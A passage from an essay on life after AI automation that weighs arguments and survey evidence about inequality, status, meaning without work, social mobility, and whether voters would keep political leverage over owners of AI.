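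Trammell and Patel can't count only the unpleasant half of human nature. But working for other people can give someone an occupation and a rank without making the group any richer. Suppose 99 people each receive $50,000 a year from the government, and one owner has an income of $10 million a year. If the 99 each spend $10,000 on one another's concerts, lessons and haircuts, they all have some paid work, and the best singer earns more than the worst. But together they can't buy any more land or robot-made goods than before, because every dollar one of them earns comes from another. Only spending by the owner can change that, and she would have to spend about a quarter of her income on their services to raise their incomes by half.

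### What would stay scarce

Other writers expect people to compete for whatever robots can't make more of. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expects land on Earth and authentic old art to become much more valuable if humanity grows and spreads into space. He doesn't think a society in which some people merely own more prestige goods would be especially bad. In another post on the blog, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he says most people would be fine even if a few oligarchs captured nearly everything. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has pledged a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate, so Alexander jokes that the worst that can happen to anyone is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

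Alexander's reassurance relies on the generosity of a few people. It also treats land as a collector's item, although richer buyers can push people out of their homes, as with the seafront houses. Influence is scarce too, because a law either passes or fails, so when an owner gets her way with the legislature, those who wanted something else lose.

How much people would mind the gap depends heavily on whom they compare themselves with. In the earlier example, the economy is a hundred times as rich as today's and has a Gini coefficient of 0.95, and 99 per cent of people would have four times today's average income. The table applies the comparison formula, where θ is the weight of other people's incomes, to a woman who starts on today's average income. It uses the Swedish figure of 0.5 to 0.7 points of life satisfaction for each doubling.

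| Whom she compares herself with | θ | Change in her life satisfaction, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | +1 to +1.4 |
| The 99 per cent | 0.5 | +0.5 to +0.7 |
| The average of the whole economy | 0.5 | −0.7 to −0.9 |

In the last row she is four times as rich as before, but the average has risen a hundredfold. If she compares herself with the whole economy, any θ above 0.3 leaves her less satisfied than she is today. This extrapolates far beyond the incomes researchers have studied. Thompson may be right that letting the rich move to other planets would help, because people would stop seeing them. British manual workers in 1962 mostly compared themselves with people like themselves, as in the middle row, but someone who spends her evenings watching the owners on a screen is closer to the last row.

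### Income and meaning

People want more from their lives than satisfaction. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, Stevenson, an economist who with Justin Wolfers disputes the Easterlin paradox, distinguishes life satisfaction from a sense of meaning and finds that the two relate differently to income. In Gallup surveys from 2019 to 2021, average life satisfaction rose with the logarithm of a country's income per person, with a correlation of about 0.8. She sees no satiation point so far, though she doesn't rule one out at higher incomes.

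Gallup also asked people in 132 countries whether they felt their lives had an important purpose or meaning. People in poor countries were more likely to say yes. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that this difference disappeared once they took into account how religious people were.

Getting richer could still reduce people's sense of meaning. If countries become less religious because they get richer, wealth reduces meaning by weakening religion, and comparing equally religious countries hides this effect. If religion declines for unrelated reasons, wealth isn't the cause. We can't tell which is true by comparing countries at one point in time.

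Japanese data are more hopeful. Since 2024 the government has asked people to rate their *ikigai*, their sense of what makes life worth living, from 0 to 10. Richer people report slightly more of it, but the link is much weaker than for life satisfaction. Volunteering and taking part in community life matter more. If that holds elsewhere, an automated economy could make people much more satisfied with their lives while adding very little to their sense of purpose.

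In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, the economist Ioana Marinescu argues that governments can replace the income from lost jobs, especially if AI makes the economy much more productive, but will find it harder to replace the meaning those jobs gave people. She cites the American trial that paid people $1,000 a month, in which recipients' satisfaction rose and then faded, and evidence that people who lose their jobs are more likely to die in the years that follow. The evidence on deaths may not apply to full automation, because people who lose a job today also lose income, and most of their friends still have work.

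Marinescu borrows two ideas from the philosopher John Danaher to explain what income doesn't replace. If machines grow the food and cure the sick, people's own efforts make little difference to the world, so they have less to be proud of, which Danaher calls the severance problem. They also have fewer chances to do something valuable for others, which he calls the agency problem.

Marinescu thinks people can escape both through their attitude to what they do. Her example is the hero of Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets in Tokyo with great care and is content. But strangers need the toilets he cleans, and he would find it harder to feel that his work mattered if a robot had already cleaned them every morning before he arrived.

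Not everyone finds meaning at work. Stevenson cites research in which lower-income workers felt a greater sense of purpose after they retired. Lawyers and programmers may therefore miss their jobs more than warehouse workers do, as long as the warehouse workers have the security and respect that retirees get and unemployed people rarely do.

### Rank, and the hope of moving up

People also get social standing from their jobs. Stevenson describes how many men lost their standing as providers as manual work declined, and how some then withdrew from their families and neighbourhoods. In Britain's early Industrial Revolution, output per head grew for decades while real wages barely moved. She argues that the protests of the time, by the Luddites who broke machines and the Chartists who demanded the vote, were as much about status and control as about pay. The protesters didn't bring down the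 social order, but Parliament began to regulate factories and in 1833 banned factory work for children under nine.

Stevenson's other precedent is housework. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners should have freed millions of hours, but at first people came to expect cleaner houses and whiter clothes. In 1965 American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework, more than mothers and fathers now spend combined. Stevenson expects AI to raise standards in offices in the same way before it frees anyone's time. The example also shows how quickly an advance that could have satisfied a want can instead raise the standard people expect.

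People can bear losing their rank more easily if they have a chance of regaining it. Alexander sets out the argument that automation would remove that chance. AI would found companies as well as work for them, and everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate. Someone who started out a thousand times richer than her neighbour would stay that much richer forever.

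Spending could still reduce the lead of the rich. Suppose a man owns $10 million and a woman $10,000, and both earn 20 per cent a year. He spends half his returns, while she reinvests all of hers and lives on a payment from the government. She catches up with him after about 80 years, or just under 60 if she can also save $10,000 a year out of the payment. She never catches up if he also reinvests all his returns.

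Alexander thinks age might come to matter more than class. Someone who gets $50,000 from the government and invests half of it in a year when capital returns a thousandfold would have $25 million, while a person born later would start with only the payment. He also expects some fortunes to shrink as rich people divide them among many children, and others to stay whole.

Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reports a poll in which American workers earning under $50,000 worried that AI would make it harder to move up. Hirschman argued that people tolerate others' success as long as they expect their own turn, so a visible end to mobility could make inequality feel much worse even if incomes didn't change. But aristocracies lasted for centuries with very little mobility. By Runciman's definition, people resent lacking something only if they think they could have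 had it. The generation that grew up expecting to rise would probably be the angriest, and its grandchildren might accept the owners' wealth as normal.

### Whether voters would keep their power

Alexander thinks that if most people rejected the distribution of wealth, they would have a way to change it. Voters put up with great fortunes partly because they believe that capitalism drives growth, and he expects them to be less generous to immortal, unemployed plutocrats whom nobody needs. If taxes kept the return on wealth below the economy's growth rate, old fortunes would gradually shrink relative to the economy. Such taxes would still slow growth, but they would no longer lower wages.

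Others argue that the vote would lose its force. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so strikes and mutinies can hurt them. If machines did these jobs, people would have little to withhold. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI tokens, compares such a government with oil states that live on rents and neglect their citizens, and urges lawmakers to pass the tax while they still have an incentive to. The paper overstates the neglect when it claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both states give their citizens free health care and many public jobs, but little say in government. In 2011, when protesters were toppling other Arab rulers, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of new spending, mostly on housing. This seems closer to Acemoglu and Robinson's account, in which a frightened elite pays when the threat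 is real, than to simple neglect.

Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends the optimistic view. They write that voters don't want to starve, and that if AI displaced most workers, the majority would demand redistribution, not a poor minority. They also reject the comparison with oil states. Rentier state theory, which they take from the economist Hazem Beblawi, is about governments that live on money from abroad that only a few citizens help to collect. A government that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or shut down production.

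But this reply gives the leverage to the owners. If 1 per cent of people own the AI, a government that fears a tax strike has to listen to that 1 per cent. Goldstein and Salib answer that redistribution would spread ownership, but this assumes redistribution has already begun.

A better argument is based on elections. Politicians who need a majority have a strong incentive to tax or seize the assets of a small minority, and if a single company owned all the AI, taking it over would be easy and popular. This argument holds as long as votes decide who governs. A ruler who ignores an election today needs thousands of soldiers, police officers and officials to go along with him, but he would need far fewer if machines obeyed him directly.

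Goldstein and Salib accept that the risk of revolution might disappear, leaving elites no special reason to share, but they give two reasons to doubt that it will. New technology might put powerful weapons within reach of ordinary citizens, giving leaders more reason to fear them. AI agents with their own goals might also be poor and want redistribution. Either could keep elites sharing, though few people would want to live in a society whose fairness depends on its citizens being able to build such weapons.

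Norway, which Goldstein and Salib mention, shows that a democracy can fund itself partly from oil and stay responsive to its citizens. Unlike the Gulf monarchies, it was a democracy before it found oil, so countries that are already democratic when automation arrives have better prospects. But most Norwegian adults work and pay income tax, so Norway doesn't show how a government behaves when it doesn't need its people's work or taxes. *Intelligence Curse* proposes acting while people still have leverage, by building AI that assists workers instead of replacing them and by making institutions more democratic.

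The economist Branko Milanovic (2026) adds in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI* that control of AI is a separate matter from income. He compares giving every citizen non-tradable shares in AI companies with nationalising the companies and paying out the profits. People would receive similar amounts either way, but only nationalisation would give an outside body control of the companies. He thinks the companies' founders want to move much of political life beyond popular control. People might accept the founders' wealth but still refuse to allow this.

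### What Americans say about sharing the wealth

Recent surveys suggest that many Americans already think the system is unfair. In December 2025, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,265 people to choose between two descriptions of the country. In response, 64 per cent said the elite had rigged it, and 26 per cent said it was mostly fair to those who work hard. Trump voters were almost evenly split. *Americans’ Views of Economic Inequality, Its Causes and Who Should Fix It* (Fry, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, finds that among people who think there is too much inequality, the share who want to rebuild the economic system completely has grown since 2019. If people object to unfairness more than to inequality, these beliefs are a worse sign for an AI economy than the size of the gap between rich and poor.

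Most Americans also want a share of the wealth from AI. In Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*, majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents agreed that everyone should benefit directly. Most groups preferred cash from a tax on AI profits, but the youngest respondents preferred a stake in the companies. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found that 69 per cent of 1,690 adults favoured making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. When the question named Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed the idea, support fell to 64 per cent overall and from 59 to 48 per cent among Republicans.

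Support drops further when people have to choose or hear objections. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) let people pick any of seven policies. Only 40 per cent picked the most popular one, a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend, though just 9 per cent wanted the government to do nothing. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) tested 79 policies and gave people short arguments for and against each one before they answered. More people supported than opposed 61 of the policies even then, but those on jobs and training did much better than those on taxes, income support or ownership.

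Other evidence also points to a preference for work. Ramamurti, in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, found that people preferred a government job guarantee to a basic income. Even among young people and non-voters, who were keener than others, fewer than 30 per cent saw the freedom to pursue their interests as a benefit of a world without jobs. AEI's *Americans Still Believe in Work. The AI Crowd Hasn’t Gotten the Memo* reports that almost 80 per cent of Wisconsin voters backed work requirements for welfare in 2023.

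These answers fit Marinescu's worry about meaning and Thompson's expectation that people will still want to work for one another. But the people who gave them live in a country where most adults have jobs, and where someone who lives on government cheques seems to be living off other people's work. Nobody knows whether they would feel the same if no jobs were available.

Wide support doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that people in both parties worry about AI's effect on jobs and have little confidence in either party to manage it. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, notes that people who feel threatened by AI ask for more than compensation. Some want to slow the technology down, regulate it or protect existing jobs, and others want training. A majority unhappy with AI may therefore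 not agree on what to demand.

### Evidence against each side

Thompson would be wrong if people stopped paying more for human work once machines did it better and more cheaply, or if people whose own incomes were secure and rising became angrier as the largest fortunes grew. Surveys could detect such anger within a few years by following the same people and asking whom they compare themselves with. Those who expect a bitter contest over land and status would be wrong if rents in sought-after places stayed a steady share of ordinary incomes while the owners' wealth multiplied, and if people with secure incomes lost interest in rank.

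Goldstein and Salib's view would be in serious doubt if majorities voted for a share of AI profits in several elections and didn't get it. An automated police force that answered to one person would be stronger evidence against it, even if people kept receiving benefits. Their opponents would be wrong if governments came to rely on taxing AI for most of their revenue, strikes stopped being effective, and benefits still kept pace with the economy for decades.

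Alaska is an early and ambiguous case. Its government relies largely on an oil fund and still answers to voters, yet the dividend it pays residents has lost most of its value. Much of the money has gone to schools and roads instead, so the state has given Alaskans less cash without neglecting them.

Protecting voters' leverage unnecessarily is a less serious mistake than protecting it too late. A country would waste some money and perhaps some growth if its voters would have kept their leverage anyway, but if it waits for proof that they are losing it, they may no longer be able to do anything about it.
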